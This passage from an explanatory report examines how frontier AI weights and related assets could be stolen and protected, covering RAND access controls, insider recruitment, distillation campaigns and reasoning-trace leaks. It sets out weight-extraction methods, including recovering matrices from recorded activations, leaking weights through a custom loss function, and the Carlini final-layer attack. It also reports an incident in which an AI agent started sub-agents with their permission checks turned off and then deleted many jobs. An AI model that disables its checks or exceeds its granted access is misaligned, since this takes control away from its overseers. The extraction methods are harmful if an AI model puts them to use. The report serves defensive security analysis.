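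Public progress towards such devices has been slow. NVIDIA's confidential accelerators already provide isolation and attestation, but they depend on processors that cheap physical attacks can defeat. In November 2026, Amir reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD was building physical protection into the silicon of some of its products. The chip appears to be one of its Versal series, which customers can reconfigure for different tasks, and not one of the large accelerators that run frontier models.

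## Staff access for research and fine-tuning

A sealed device that only accepts prompts and returns answers would be enough for a model's customers, but the developer's staff also have to change the model, test it and find out why it behaves as it does. Many existing workflows for these jobs, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give whoever runs them full access to the weights, as RAND points out, and anyone with that access can save a copy.

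### What each job needs from the model

| Job | What staff need to get back | Must a person read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the model | Speed, memory use and error reports | No |
| Evaluation | Answers, sometimes with the probability of each token | No |
| Fine-tuning | Measures of progress, and a changed model they can run | No |
| Compressing or converting the file | Measures of lost accuracy | Rarely |
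| Debugging | Logs, and sometimes the numbers inside one layer | Sometimes, but usually only a few |
| Interpretability research | The numbers inside the model as it runs, and often the weights | Often |

Research and fine-tuning software almost always needs access to the weights, but the staff who use it mostly don't. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities sends it questions and scores the answers, much as a customer would, though perhaps with the safeguards turned off. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the researcher only picks the training examples and settings and watches the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. An engineer who finds that a converted model produces nonsense may need to compare one layer, a small part of the file, in the old and new versions.

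Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, is the hardest job to accommodate. Researchers record activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Many also analyse the weights to see how one part of the model affects another. Researchers often can't predict which parts of the model they will need, so any fixed restriction may get in their way.

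### Using a model without having it

People can misuse a model without getting its weights, as happened at Anthropic in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the route stayed open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

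Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described what appears to be the same case. A group that included a contractor guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reported in April that Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes this as perhaps the most significant of several recent incidents at the company. The unapproved use was serious because Mythos Preview was running on this route without the filters that block help with biological weapons. But the contractors could use the model only while Anthropic's machines accepted their key. If they had copied the weights during those weeks, the 90-minute response would have come far too late.

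From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people also had the same kind of approved access, using Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic now thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. No company could give 50,000 people readable weights and expect to keep them secret. It can let that many people use a model because it can monitor their requests and cut off their access, although Anthropic's filters and the logs of what the filters flagged were both off on these platforms. A company therefore needs to consider who may use a model separately from who could copy it.

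### Letting staff use only reviewed functions

At SL3, RAND would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly and require them to work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests that this interface could be the server that runs any code but caps its output, a short list of functions that the security team has reviewed, or an isolated room.

For ordinary use, the reviewed function takes in text and returns tokens or the model's scores for them. Fine-tuning needs two more functions, which RAND would open only to trusted researchers:

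1. The forward pass takes embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens, and returns the results of the model's final layer. The researcher's software compares these results with the desired ones and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which changing each result would change the loss.
2. Backpropagation takes this gradient, works backwards through the layers and returns the gradient for the inputs.

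RAND doesn't explain how the weights then change. The protected server would presumably have to update them itself, because a full set of updates is as large as the model. The researcher could still choose the training examples and goal without seeing the weights.

Such functions are hard to review because requests that are harmless individually can add up to a theft. RAND's example is a function that returns one weight when given its position in the file. One weight is practically useless to a thief, but a short program can request every weight in turn. At a million requests a second, it would have all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's weights in 32 days. The security team would have to consider what someone could learn from every possible series of requests.

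RAND also warns against letting engineers write their own loss function and see the result. Loss functions often legitimately need to read the weights, since a common training technique penalises large weights. A dishonest engineer could write a function that returns the first weight as its "loss", then run it again for the second, and so on. Offering a fixed menu of loss functions would prevent this, but researchers would have to wait for someone to review any new function they wanted to use.

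Activations can give away the weights as well. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W to get new activations y:

y = Wx

Suppose a researcher can record both x and y. If x has 10,000 entries, then 10,000 sufficiently different recordings are enough to work out W. With the recordings side by side as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, the calculation is

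Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

Rounding makes the answer approximate, but more recordings would reduce the error. A tool that never reads the weights file could therefore leak a whole matrix through the activations for one long document. However, Y is as large as W, so the thief has to take out at least as many numbers as W contains. A limit on total output would slow this theft, even though each recording looks like ordinary research.

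### An isolated room

In the isolated room, researchers can use the weights however they like and run any software, including the interpretability tools that the other two interfaces don't allow. The company disables USB ports, Bluetooth and all other external links on the machines, and guards make sure nobody carries electronic storage in or out.

Searching staff for storage devices works because people can carry very little data without one, although they can still remember ideas. One written character can represent a 4-bit weight, so someone copying two characters a second for eight hours a day would need about 95,000 years to write out 1 TB. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the same amount, so a single failed search could let someone take the weights.

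RAND considers the isolated room promising for the most flexible kinds of research but more expensive and harder to scale than the alternatives. For a frontier model, the room would need enough chips to run the model, and many more to retrain it. Somebody also has to check the results researchers take out, which is harder for a large file of activations than for a page of conclusions.

### How many people should have access

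RAND's SL3 sets a different ceiling for each kind of access, with no ceiling on how many people may simply use the model.

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people | What one dishonest person could attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code, with capped output | 100 | A slow leak |
| Working freely on an isolated network | 50 | Copying everything onto a smuggled device |
| Making full copies of the weights | 20 | Sending a copy to the wrong place, if the other approvers miss it |

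RAND doesn't explain how it chose these numbers. The first number is also twice the 50 accounts RAND suggests for the capped server, and even 50 accounts could leak more than the server's cap allows.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights without cutting access aggressively, for example to the low tens of people. Others said this was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND responded that safer interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

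The formula for leaks among outside recipients supports this, once it allows for attempts that fail. If each of N people has a chance q of trying to steal the weights in a given year, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − q × s)^N

The table again uses one person in a thousand as an illustration.

| People with access | Readable weights, every attempt succeeds | Restricted interface, one attempt in ten succeeds |
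|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 22% |

In this calculation, 100 people behind a good interface pose a smaller risk than 20 people who can read the weights directly. The experts who wanted drastic cuts in access are right about a company whose researchers load the weights on ordinary servers. Their opponents have a better case if the interface works, but they need evidence from people who have seriously tried to get weights through it. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an outside team employee credentials to try this. The calculation also treats would-be thieves as independent, whereas a foreign intelligence service would look for the person most likely to agree and then help that person succeed.

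The number of people with access at today's developers is hard to establish. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives no figure. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there with Anthropic staff about how many people count as "sophisticated insiders" under the company's security policy. He said readers would expect the term to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if it also covered people at cloud companies who can access the machines.

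An Anthropic employee replied that the definition was meant to cover people with authorised access to the weights. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access, and thought those inside Anthropic would probably outnumber those outside. The employee added that people with authorised access may still be unable to take the weights away, and that keeping their number no larger than necessary is one of the challenges of security. But the written definition is broader, covering access to "systems that process model weights", and the employee couldn't explain the wording. Both of Habryka's figures are guesses, but the gap between them is large enough to change what the policy commits Anthropic to.

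### Recruiting an insider

RAND explains that a foreign government's spies can pretend to be anyone when they recruit an employee, and can fit their story to the employee's beliefs. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too quickly, the spies might propose a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. They can also start by asking for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and then threaten to expose the employee. A capable state may train people for years before they apply for a job at the company.

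Background checks can miss such people. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, although intelligence agencies screen their staff more thoroughly than most companies do. RAND's SL3 still includes checks on every employee and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds a programme modelled on the one the US uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

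RAND also wants employees to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. This suggests that reporting could help, but in most cases nobody seems to have noticed anything, and the finding doesn't cover insiders who were never caught.

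### Two-person approval

Two-person approval makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or one stolen account, to reach the weights. In the version Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee requesting access logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period.

Requiring a colleague to approve access is a strong defence against a stolen account, because the intruder has to deceive or compromise a second person too. It is weaker against a researcher who has a genuine reason to ask, because the colleague sees a plausible request and approves it. What the researcher can do next depends on the interface.

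People who rarely see a bad request may also stop looking carefully. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described this problem among staff who check commands proposed by Claude Code, its coding agent. Their reviews seemed to offer weak protection against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews found nothing malicious. Approvers may take more care with requests for weights, which are rarer and more obviously sensitive. A company could test this by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse.

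The people who use this procedure are among the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's protections aren't designed to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against such insiders. These insiders were still out of scope in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's second risk report. Anthropic still listed two-person approval as one of ten controls, but it had redacted caveats to six of them, and outsiders can't tell which six.

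RAND goes further by requiring two people to approve every update to sensitive code at SL3, with no way around the rule. At SL4, changes to the code of the weight interface also have to wait at least 24 hours. Without the delay, someone who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. SL4 also requires further approval before any two people can physically reach the protected machines, in case both are dishonest.

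AI agents complicate staff access controls because they can act with an employee's access. The same commentary describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and people found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Nobody stole anything, but requiring a colleague's approval offers little protection if the approved employee then gives that access to an unsupervised agent.

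Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 1, 2027, for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. This could catch misuse of approved access that the approver could not have foreseen, but only if the records cover every employee and agent on the sensitive machines.

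### What restriction costs research

There is little public evidence of how much these measures slow research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely.

RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so much outside code. Securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. The 24-hour rule would also slow research. If an interpretability researcher needed a new measurement added to the interface and had to revise it ten times, the rule alone would take up ten days. On an ordinary server, the same researcher might try all ten versions in an afternoon.

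A company could reduce this drawback by letting researchers develop methods on an open model, whose weights need no protection, and use the restricted interface only for the final experiments. This would work better for research on general techniques than for investigating why the newest model behaves strangely.

Some restrictions seem to slow staff very little. In May 2025, Anthropic said that its stricter rules for reviewing code hadn't significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped with routine reviews. Isolation looks much more disruptive. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical after initial discussions that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it then built prototype environments and ran workloads in them to test how much isolation affected productivity.

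By October, Anthropic had a prototype of its key workflows under extreme security, although it had not focused on equally strong physical protections. It has not published a figure for the lost productivity. It now plans to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. Inference is a sensible place to start because nobody has to read the weights to serve a model.

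## Outputs, smaller models and know-how that carry part of a model's value

A thief who can't copy a company's weights could still take other things that carry some of the model's value. Most are far smaller than the weights, so a limit on outgoing data does little to protect them. The table shows how long a thief would need to send each one out under a cap of 50 GB a year, which is RAND's 5 percent applied to a 1 TB model.

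| Target | What it gives a thief | Example size | Time to leave under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The working model | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 31 years |
| Checkpoint from the training run | An unfinished model | About the same | 31 years |
| Smaller model from the same company | A weaker working model | 100 GB | 2 years |
| Answers, hidden reasoning or fine-tuning data | Material for training another model | 86 MB (10,750 examples) | 15 hours |
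| Training code | Many of the methods, ready to run | 40 MB (a million lines) | 7 hours |
| One research insight | A better way to build models | 2 KB (a page of text) | About a second |

The 86 MB assumes 2,000 tokens per example. The cap is irrelevant to ordinary answers, because the company sends those to its customers anyway.

### How distillation works

A developer who distils a model sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains a second model to produce the same answers. The first model is the teacher and the second is the student. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

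loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigned to that token. A token the student assigned 10 percent adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it assigned 50 percent adds 0.7. Over many examples, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

The saved text leaves out much of what the teacher computed. For one word in an answer, the teacher might have given three candidates probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, but the customer sees only the word it picked. A developer with all three probabilities can train the student to match them, so the student learns more from each answer. Public services reveal few or none of these probabilities, so an outsider needs more examples.

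Even so, a useful set of examples can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

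Distillation is legal and common, and companies use it on their own large models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is about outsiders who distill a company's models without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

### What distillation can't copy

According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. One reason is that the student model learns only from the answers that prompts draw out of the teacher model. A million answers about programming transfer very little of the teacher's ability in chemistry, and nobody can ask about an ability they don't know the teacher has. The student must also be large and well trained enough to learn from the answers, so its developer still pays for most of an ordinary training run.

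Refusals also limit distillation. If the service refuses to help with biological weapons, the distiller receives refusals instead of instructions, but someone with the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards either, because its developer chooses which behaviour to imitate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign developers strip out security protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation can therefore spread a model's ordinary abilities without its restrictions, but it is a poor way to get the restricted abilities.

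Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports distillation campaigns by seven China-based labs since February, all against models that anyone could use. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access to a model therefore protects its outputs and reduces the number of places that need a copy of its weights.

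### The US advisory of September 2026

The most detailed official accusation comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

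In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Google reported a much smaller campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few months. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or 128 GB of text. All of it left Anthropic's servers as normal answers, and it would be about a twelfth of the size of Kimi K3.

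The Chinese government rejected the advisory the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions.

China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) report both statements in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, and complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The ministry is right that distillation is normal, and the agencies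 themselves call it legitimate. But they object mainly to the scale, disguised access and broken terms of use, which the ministry's defence doesn't address.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the US government is tightening chip export controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

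The main test case is Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot AI trained using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July, and Randy Xia of Moonshot AI replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

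Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3's main training run. Moonshot AI could still have briefly fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers at the end, or used older Claude models, which the agencies say it had been distilling since at least mid-2025. Anthropic says one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, but doesn't name the lab in its overview.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim about K3, and that some highlighted its technical innovations. K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model distilled from another can surpass it in one area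 if the developer adds its own training, so the ranking shows that Moonshot AI did more than imitate but doesn't rule out distillation.

The advisory contains an error that makes it harder to rely on. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's first release. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong.

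The alleged volume of distilled text is small next to the trillions of words used to train a large model. Even tens of billions of tokens would be around 1 percent of the total or less, which is too little to account for a model's general knowledge. But it is plenty for the later rounds of training, which teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, the skills the agencies say the companies targeted. Distillation probably saved the companies much of the cost of that later training, but they still needed their own chips and engineering for the main training run.

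### What a company can do about distillation

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts and usage, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make the student model worse without its developer knowing why. They would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

Detection has a more basic weakness, because labs can get a model's outputs without sending the prompts themselves. Anthropic says some labs buy saved conversations from services that resell access to Claude, often without the users' knowledge. The prompts in those conversations came from people who wanted the answers, so they don't look like a distillation campaign. Anthropic can try to close the resellers' accounts, but it can't recover the conversations.

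Once a distilled model has been trained, it keeps its abilities however good detection becomes. Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible for future generations, since a developer that depends on distillation has to keep getting access to the newest teacher model. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

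### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is more valuable to someone distilling the model than the answer alone. A trace for a hard mathematics problem may contain thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections, while the answer may be a single number, from which a student model learns almost nothing about how to solve the problem.

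Companies therefore often hide the trace or show only a summary. Hiding it affects customers less than restricting the answers would, because most of them don't need it. It also reduces the data leaving the protected machines, which is why Thiergart and colleagues suggested it as a way to work within an egress limit. But it makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

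Anthropic says that as it improves its defences, labs keep finding new ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Xint disclosed a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. The flaw could have made it cheaper to distil a rival model. Exploiting it didn't require the weights, so even perfect weight security would not have reduced the risk.

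### Recovering a layer through the public service

Distillation imitates a model, but researchers have also recovered a small part of a model's actual weights from its outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in fees.

This layer is unusually exposed because it does one simple multiplication. It takes a list of numbers h from the rest of the model and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

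z = Wh

If h has 1,024 entries, as in Ada, every list of scores z is a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of W, although z has about 50,000 entries. Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out the number of columns and, from the patterns the lists share, W itself, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The number of columns was a secret detail of the model's design. Carlini and colleagues also found it for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering that model's whole layer would cost under $2,000.

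The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. The attack used two features together, one that reported the probabilities of likely tokens and another that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI stopped those adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities, which made the attack much harder.

Even without these changes, the attack would not have come close to stealing the model. The layers before the last one include steps that aren't simple multiplications, so the same calculation doesn't work on them. The final layer also holds only a tiny share of a large model's weights. One with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and 10,000 columns, for example, would hold 1.6 billion, or 0.06 percent of the number in Kimi K3. RAND doubted that even 1 percent of a model would be meaningfully useful.

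### Smaller models and unfinished ones

A company's cheaper models may be easier to steal than its best one. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up 100 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the company may run it at more sites because it is popular and inexpensive. If it shares a site with a 1 TB model and the company sets one cap of 50 GB a year on outgoing data for both, a thief could copy out the smaller model in two years, compared with 20 for the larger one.

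How much a thief loses by stealing the smaller model instead of the larger one depends on the gap in ability between them. A good distilled model may do everyday coding almost as well as its teacher but fail on the hardest research problems. That might satisfy a criminal group but probably not a rival developer. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest model whose theft would do serious harm.

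Checkpoints from the middle of a training run are different because they are as large as the finished weights. An egress limit protects them equally well, provided that the company keeps them behind it. Their value to a rival is roughly the computation they save:

cost left to pay = cost of the full run × (1 − share completed)

A thief who stole a checkpoint from 60 percent of the way through a $200 million training run would still have to spend $80 million to finish it. At 95 percent, the remaining cost would be $10 million. The thief would also need training data and code, and training would resume less smoothly without the optimizer state that a full checkpoint includes.

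A checkpoint from the end of the main run, before fine-tuning, may be the most attractive of these to a thief. It has most of the finished model's knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who stole it could supply the missing fine-tuning by distilling the public version of the same model.

### Fine-tuning data and training code

Fine-tuning data includes model answers written by experts, people's ratings of answers, and practice tasks that a program can grade. A rival could use this data to improve any model it owned, and replacing it can be expensive. If specialists wrote 100,000 examples at $100 each, the set would cost $10 million, but at 2,000 tokens per example it would take up only 800 MB. A company can't easily confine such data to a few guarded servers, because outside vendors and their contractors often produce it.

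Engineers who work on training code must be able to read it, and it is small enough to copy in seconds. It can save a rival months of work on problems such as keeping thousands of chips busy. But much of it may be of little use without the chips and data it was written for, and the rival would have to adapt the rest.

Thieves seek this kind of material. According to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

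### RAND's levels for research insights

The scheme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built for research methods covers insights from every stage of a model's life: methods for the main training run, for fine-tuning, and for making the finished model run faster or answer better. It lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from RAND's earlier list for weights, and six are new:

- eavesdropping or watching from outside the building
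- doing the same from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights

Five of the six need no access to the company's computers. The experts RAND consulted rated several of the 44 vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. They were most worried about methods that target people, such as getting an employee to talk too freely at a conference.

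The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research into areas and letting each person see only what they need. Each of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) is meant to stop the same class of attacker as the matching level for weights.

| Level | How the company divides its research | Examples of other added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Software that detects intrusions on important machines |
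| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with a list of approved people | Labels on sensitive documents, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart | Approval by two people, soundproof rooms, travel rules |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style clearances, separate suppliers for each compartment |

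Dividing the research among separate groups reduces the damage from leaks, even if it doesn't make a leak less likely. Suppose a company has ten important insights and 500 researchers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If everyone knows all ten insights, the chance of a leak that year is 39 percent, and the company loses an average of 3.9 insights a year. If each insight is known only to a separate group of 50, the chance of a leak is still 39 percent, but the average loss falls to about 0.5 insights a year.

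AI tools make divisions between teams harder to maintain, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's methods to another. At ISL4, companies would have to stop using assistants that run on outside servers. The experts mostly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about whether the more disruptive measures were worth it. Those from the intelligence community generally considered advanced physical protection essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was.

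### When a thief changes targets

Better protection for weights may lead a thief to choose something else. The value of that protection then depends on how good the thief's next option is:

expected gain = chance of success × value to the thief

The numbers below are invented, for a rival developer that has its own chips and researchers. They leave out the cost of each attempt.

| Target | Value | Chance of success at first | Expected gain | Chance after the company improves weight security | Expected gain |
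|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 | 40% | 40 | 5% | 5 |
| Distillation | 30 | 90% | 27 | 90% | 27 |
| Insights | 60 | 30% | 18 | 30% | 18 |

The company has cut the chance of losing its weights by seven-eighths, but the rival's best option has fallen only from 40 to 27, about a third. Cutting the remaining 5 percent chance to zero wouldn't affect this rival, because it has already switched to distillation. A state can also try all three at once, and then stopping one still prevents a loss.

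The result is very different for someone who can't train models, such as a criminal group with no research staff. Insights and distillation data are worth almost nothing to such a group. If those two rows were zero, the same improvement would cut the group's best option from 40 to 5. Weight security therefore protects better against those who want a finished model than against developers who want to catch up.

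Some things are available only from the weights. A thief who has them can use abilities that the company blocks or has never released, without anyone watching. The thief can also retrain the model or study its internals, perhaps to find ways around the safeguards on the public version. Stolen weights are also an ideal teacher model for distillation, because the thief can see every probability and reasoning trace and the company has no account to close.

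Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' insight levels build on weight security, but they accept that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. For a state that already has chips and researchers, the insights could be more useful than the weights, even though they would be less well protected.

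## What a thief needs besides the weights

RAND named only two prerequisites for misusing stolen weights. A thief needs enough computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture, which might be inferred from the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, said a thief can't always work out the full architecture from the weights and also needs some understanding of machine learning. He called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That comparison is fair, but obstacles that are small for a government can still stop a criminal group.

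### What the file leaves out

A weights file normally labels each matrix and records its dimensions. A thief can see how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts each one contains, but not the calculations between the matrices. For example, a thief could count Kimi K3's 896 experts but couldn't tell from the matrices that 16 of them should process each token. Developers usually record such choices in a short configuration file.

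| Missing piece | What it does | How a thief might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Sets details such as the number of experts per token | Guess from published designs and test each guess |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered tokens and back | Use a published one, if the developer has released it |
| Inference code | Runs the calculations at a useful speed | Adapt open software |
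| Number format | Defines how stored bits turn back into weights | Try the known formats |
| Chat and tool format | Marks where questions, reasoning and tool results begin and end | Experiment, or copy a related open model |
| Agent software | Lets the model run programs and work through long tasks | Use published tools |

The tokenizer is small but essential. Kimi K3 has about 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and its weights don't include the word that token 5,000 stands for.

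A thief can test a guess about the configuration by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text, because a wrong setting usually makes the predictions worse. Suppose ten settings are unknown and each has four plausible values. If the thief can test each setting separately, 4 × 10 = 40 trials are enough. If one wrong setting hides whether the others are right, the thief may have to search up to 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. For a model that resembles published ones, the number of trials should be much closer to 40 than to a million.

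### Mixtral's weekend without official code

The best public test of whether people can use weights without the code came in December 2023, when Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B as a torrent on a Friday. The usual open software didn't support the model until the following Monday, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. Outsiders learned basic facts about the design from the metadata that came with the weights, and someone fine-tuned the model within two days.

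A group called DiscoResearch wrote its own code for the model. The page for that version, *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert*, reports a score of 71.7 on MMLU, slightly above the 67.9 that a later compression study measured under its own conditions. When the group changed the code to follow equations from other papers on mixture-of-experts models, benchmark scores rose by a few percent, but a user complained that the model had started failing a riddle and writing incorrect code. DiscoResearch replied that the change didn't seem to match Mistral's implementation and offered the earlier version again, whereas a thief who relied on benchmarks might have kept the incorrect version.

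Mixtral was an easy case because it has 46.7 billion parameters and a design close to published ones. A thief would therefore probably need at least a few days for a frontier model with an unfamiliar architecture.

### How the developer's help speeds things up

Kimi K3 has a much less familiar design, yet outsiders were running it on July 27, 2026, the day Moonshot AI published the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support that day in vLLM, an open program for running models. Moonshot had made this possible by sharing details of the architecture in advance and contributing the first version of the code. In a preview five days earlier, vLLM (2026) explained that same-day support rarely comes from one piece of code written after an announcement. NVIDIA and AMD engineers also wrote routines for their own chips, and the hosting company Baseten had early access to the weights,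 according to its *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*.

Part of the work was managing memory. Most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far, while the others store data for every token, and the software has to keep the two synchronized. The model also applies an unusual formula called SiTU between its matrices, which vLLM's fastest 4-bit routine didn't support at first. The chat format is a Python program instead of the usual text template.

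*Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how Umans, a provider that had no advance briefing, still served K3 on release day. Umans credits the open software that was ready by then. Its first setup, on sixteen NVIDIA B200 chips, could safely handle only two agent sessions at a time. In trials with four and eight sessions, memory nearly filled up and work stopped. After Umans switched to another open program, SGLang, the same number of chips had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. If all those sessions had been active at once, each would have received fewer than three tokens a second, because the chips could generate only about 430 a second in total.

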